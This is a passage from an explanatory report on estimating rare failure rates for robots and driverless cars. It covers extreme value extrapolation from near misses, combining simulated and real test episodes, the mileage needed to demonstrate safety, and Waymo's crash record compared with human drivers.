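where $\sigma$ is the scale and $\xi$ the shape. When $\xi$ is zero, the expression becomes $p_u\,e^{-y_c/\sigma}$.

Suppose the threshold is a gap of 0.2 m, so that contact lies 0.2 m beyond it. If 2% of episodes pass the threshold and the scale is 0.05 m, the answer depends on the shape as follows:

| Shape $\xi$ | Near misses that end in contact | Contacts per 10,000 episodes |
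|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.5% | 6.9 |
| 0 | 1.8% | 3.7 |
| −0.1 | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| −0.2 | 0.03% | 0.06 |
| −0.25 | 0% | 0 |

If the shape $\xi$ is negative, the excess has a maximum of $\sigma/|\xi|$. This maximum is 0.5 m for a shape of −0.1 and 0.25 m for −0.2. At −0.25 it equals the excess at which contact occurs, so the probability of contact under the curve is zero.

There are often too few near misses to distinguish between these shapes. With $k$ independent near misses, the standard error of the estimated shape is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$. A test of 1,000 episodes gives about 20 near misses and a standard error of about 0.2, so every row of the table is plausible. With 10,000 episodes, the standard error falls to 0.06. If the estimates are $\xi=-0.1$ and $\sigma=0.05$ m, the approximate 95% interval for the contact rate runs from 0.3 to 4.5 per 10,000. Counting contacts would take about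 18,000 episodes to reach the same precision, so extrapolation saves less than half the episodes in this example, even if the curve is exactly right.

#### Choosing the threshold

A loose threshold includes ordinary episodes, to which the theory does not apply, and a strict one leaves few near misses to fit. Testers can look for a range of thresholds over which the estimated contact rate stays the same. In the example with a shape of −0.1, if the threshold is moved 5 cm closer to contact, 0.7% of episodes should remain beyond it and the scale should be 0.045 m, while the contact rate should still be 1.2 per 10,000. If the rate changes a lot when the threshold moves, the curve does not fit.

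Liu and colleagues use two plots to choose the threshold. One shows the average excess over each possible threshold, which should form a straight line wherever the Pareto curve holds. The other shows the fitted parameters, which should stay level once adjusted for the threshold. Reading these plots takes judgement, and a poorly chosen threshold can bias the estimate. Liu (2025), in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold approach*, estimates the threshold together with the model's other parameters by fitting one distribution to ordinary traffic conflicts and a Pareto tail to extreme ones. This removes an arbitrary choice but adds an assumption about how ordinary conflicts are distributed.

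#### Near misses that are not independent

If the arm hovers 10 cm from a hand for two seconds, its log may contain a hundred readings below the threshold, all from one event. Keeping only the smallest gap from each episode avoids counting that event repeatedly. Episodes that share a layout or a badly calibrated camera are also dependent, so the tester should resample whole layouts or whole days of testing, as for other intervals.

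Another option is to model the dependence. *Using extreme value theory to evaluate the leading pedestrian interval road safety intervention* (2023) examines traffic lights that give pedestrians a head start. In its model, each extreme observation can depend on the one before it.

#### Failures without a warning

Near misses are not necessarily a fair sample of collisions, even though every collision passes through small gaps on the way to contact. Suppose the robot sees the person but brakes late in 2% of episodes, and fails to see the person at all in 1 of 10,000. The late-braking episodes produce a spread of small gaps. When the robot fails to see the person, it always makes contact and never stops 5 or 10 cm away. A test of 5,000 episodes would contain about 100 near misses and have a 61% chance of containing no episode in which the robot fails to see the person. The fitted curve would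 then describe only late braking and underestimate the contact rate by 1 in 10,000.

Gaps are also no guide to harms of another sort, such as a dropped knife, or to how hard the robot hits.

#### What a shield does to the fit

A shield that acts near the boundary changes the part of the distribution that the extrapolation relies on. Suppose a shield stops the arm at a gap of 5 cm. With a shape parameter of zero, about ten in 10,000 unshielded episodes would have come closer than that, and with the shield all ten normally stop at 5 cm. A curve fitted to these gaps will tend to end before it reaches contact, so the estimated contact rate may be zero. But contact now requires the shield to fail, and ten successful stops are very little evidence about how often it does.

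A barrier filter can cause the opposite error, because it leaves many gaps just above zero. A smooth curve fitted to those gaps continues past zero and predicts contacts that a working filter would prevent. For a robot with such a filter, it is safer to estimate how often the filter has to intervene and to test separately how often its interventions fail.

#### A check against real crashes

Liu and colleagues compared extrapolated crash rates with police records for five junctions in Leeds. They simulated an hour of traffic at each junction five times, using a driving model trained on more than 1,000 hours of recorded traffic. They then fitted the Pareto curve to the shortest times to collision and scaled the result up to a year. The police had recorded one to eight crashes at each junction over three years.

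Fitting each run separately and averaging the results gave five predictions that all fell inside the 95% intervals for the real crash rates. This is a weak test because the intervals are very wide. At one junction, which had three crashes in three years, the interval runs from 0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen inside all five intervals. The predictions still have some merit, since the junction with the most crashes (2.67 a year) also had a high prediction (4.25).

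The choice of fitting method affected the predictions more than the comparison with real crashes could reveal. When Liu and colleagues pooled the five runs before fitting, only three of the five predictions fell inside the intervals. At the junction with three recorded crashes, the prediction dropped from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01, although the simulated traffic was the same. The prediction dropped because, under the published parameters, the pooled curve ends about 1.43 seconds past its threshold and a crash lies 1.40 seconds past it, so a tiny change in the curve's shape changes the prediction enormously. The scaling is also rough, because the simulated traffic matches a weekday morning rush hour and the calculation applies it to every hour of the year.

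They repeated the exercise with a standard rule-based driving model whose cars never crash. The times to collision clustered in several peaks. At four junctions the fitted shape parameter was below −1, where the estimates are invalid, and at the fifth the predicted rate was zero. A shield might produce similar results, though Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to using the model without calibrating it to the junctions.

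The learned drivers did crash in simulation, but counting those crashes gave far worse predictions than extrapolating from near misses. The counts implied no crashes a year at some junctions, 1,752 at another and 47,304 at the one with a real rate of 2.67. (A single crash in five simulated hours scales up to 1,752 a year.) Liu and colleagues suggest that the model's training data contained plenty of near misses but hardly any crashes. A simulator can therefore produce realistic near misses even when its simulated crashes are useless for estimating the real crash rate.

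### Combining simulated and real episodes

A tester who cannot trust a simulator can still use it by measuring its errors. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to robot arms. The tester runs $n$ real episodes and recreates each one in simulation, then runs $N$ more episodes in simulation only. If $Y_i$ is the score of a real episode and $f_i$ the score of its simulated copy, the simplest version of the estimate is

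$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right).$$

The sum on the right, called the rectifier, corrects the simulator's average error. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 700 simulated episodes. In 60 further episodes, each run both in simulation and on the real robot, it succeeds 78% of the time in simulation and 70% on the robot. The correction is −8 percentage points, so the estimate for the real robot is 72%.

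The interval around this estimate is valid even if the simulator is poor, because its errors show up in the paired episodes and widen the interval. Validity does require a bounded score, real scenes drawn at random from the situations of interest, and additional simulated scenes that represent the same situations. Whether the interval is any narrower than one from the real episodes alone depends mainly on the variance of the estimate, which is

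$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)}{n}.$$

Running more simulated episodes shrinks only the left-hand term. If real and simulated scores are equally variable and have correlation $\rho$, then $\mathrm{Var}(Y-f) = 2(1-\rho)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. The simulator therefore helps only if $\rho$ is above 0.5, however many episodes it runs.

Badithela and colleagues tested this on new objects with a diffusion policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate. They collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. With 60 paired objects and 700 simulated ones, the correlation averaged 0.72, and the 90% interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16 on a score from 0 to 1. Without simulation, they would have needed over a quarter more real trials to get an equally narrow interval.

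For $\pi_0$, a VLA, the correlation depended on the objects' starting positions. With four positions it was 0.59, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 20%. With only the three easier positions it was about −0.05, and the simulator did not help. Even where simulation helped, running 50,000 simulated episodes could not narrow the interval beyond the limit set by the 60 pairs.

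The additional objects in these tests came from a library of computer models, not from the same collection as the real objects. Badithela and colleagues removed models with no real counterpart in category or shape, but the two sets may still differ, so the guarantee holds only approximately for the real objects.

#### Why tails benefit less

These intervals are for averages, and the same calculation is much less useful for rare failures. Suppose a robot fails in 1% of real episodes and 1% of simulated ones. For events this rare, the correlation is approximately the share of real failures that also occur in the simulated copy of the same episode. The simulator therefore helps only if it reproduces more than half of the real failures in the matching episodes, even when its overall failure rate is correct.

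That requirement is hard to meet because a slip or a collision often depends on friction, timing and exact positions, which simulators reproduce badly. Badithela and colleagues raised the correlation by running 20 slightly different simulated starts for each real one and averaging the scores. Averaging predicts typical results well, but it smooths out the occasional bad runs that a tail measure depends on.

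Running few real episodes also means seeing few real failures. In 60 pairs, a robot with a 1% failure rate has a 55% chance of never failing. If no failure occurs in any of the 60 pairs, real or simulated, the real robot could still fail in up to 4.9% of episodes where its simulated copy does not, by the zero-failure rule. The 60 real episodes alone give the same limit, so even a million simulated episodes without a failure would not lower it.

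To get an upper limit on CVaR, one can apply the method to the average excess over a fixed threshold and put the result into the threshold formula given earlier. This limit is valid but usually very loose. For example, with a threshold of 25, a maximum cost of 1,000 and 60 pairs that agree perfectly, undetected disagreements could still add about 475 to the CVaR. Simulation is more useful here for finding dangerous situations to try on the real robot than for replacing real episodes.

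### How many miles are enough?

Driverless cars are the best example of what happens when real testing continues for long enough. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

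| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the benchmark, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the benchmark to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is 20% lower, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The top row applies the zero-failure rule to miles instead of episodes. The 80% power in the bottom row is the chance that the test detects a real improvement of that size. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by then. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed 12.5 years to cover the smallest mileage in the deaths column and about 500 years to cover the largest. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before putting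 the cars on sale.

A larger improvement takes fewer miles to demonstrate. If driverless cars caused 80% fewer deaths instead of 20% fewer, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that their death rate is below the benchmark.

#### The record to June 2026

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its safety data page compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance. The counts below follow from its published differences and percentages, and the 95% intervals allow only for chance in Waymo's own counts:

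| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The figures include crashes that the Waymo car did not cause. The estimate for injuries has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier study by Waymo researchers found an 80% reduction at 7.1 million miles.

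#### Which human drivers?

Waymo's benchmark is the average driver of a passenger vehicle on surface streets in the same counties. The benchmark gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, which matters because human injury crashes are more than three times as common per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so the results do not show whether Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo has compared its cars with such a driver in other research, but a crash rate for attentive drivers can't be calculated because nobody records how many miles they drive.

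People also leave many crashes unreported, whereas Waymo must report even minor contact. For injury crashes, Waymo therefore raises the human rate, assuming that 32% go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion does not depend on it. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries are not adjusted, which probably favours human drivers slightly.

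The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers, using about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo had 1.28 of these per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study*. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

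In the IIHS results, Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where it had driven little. Road speed may explain part of the difference in severity. Jacobs notes that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Neither comparison covers other companies, which do not have to publish comparable mileage.

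#### Severities that the data can resolve

There are enough data to estimate the rates of injury crashes and airbag deployments clearly, even for single cities and common types of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than expected of human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those expected of human drivers. A typical bad outcome for a driverless car is therefore a different kind of crash than for a human driver.

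The data are also enough to show a reduction in serious-injury crashes, both for the whole fleet and in each of the three cities where Waymo has driven most. Waymo had about 2 such crashes in San Francisco against 32 expected of human drivers, about 1 in Phoenix against 9, and none in Los Angeles against 10. Waymo also lists a 100% reduction in Atlanta, but its 8.6 million miles there are too few to establish one. Human drivers would be expected to have only about two such crashes over that distance, and drivers no safer than the average human would have a 15% chance of having none.

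Waymo's death rate remains unresolved, and the company says it has driven too few miles to report deaths separately. Its total is just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would have to drive without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, a rate below the benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. But in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. With at least one death, the 95% upper limit on the rate is at least 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is above the benchmark. The benchmark also includes freeways and rural roads, so it is a poor match for city taxis.

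The large reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely. But this inference assumes that serious crashes are fatal about as often with driverless cars as with human drivers, and three crashes are too few to check this assumption.

The record also combines many versions of Waymo's software, and a new version could be worse than the average of its predecessors. About 14 million miles without a serious injury would show with 95% confidence that a new version is no worse than human drivers by that measure. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so this would take weeks. The same check for deaths would take at least 275 million miles for every version.
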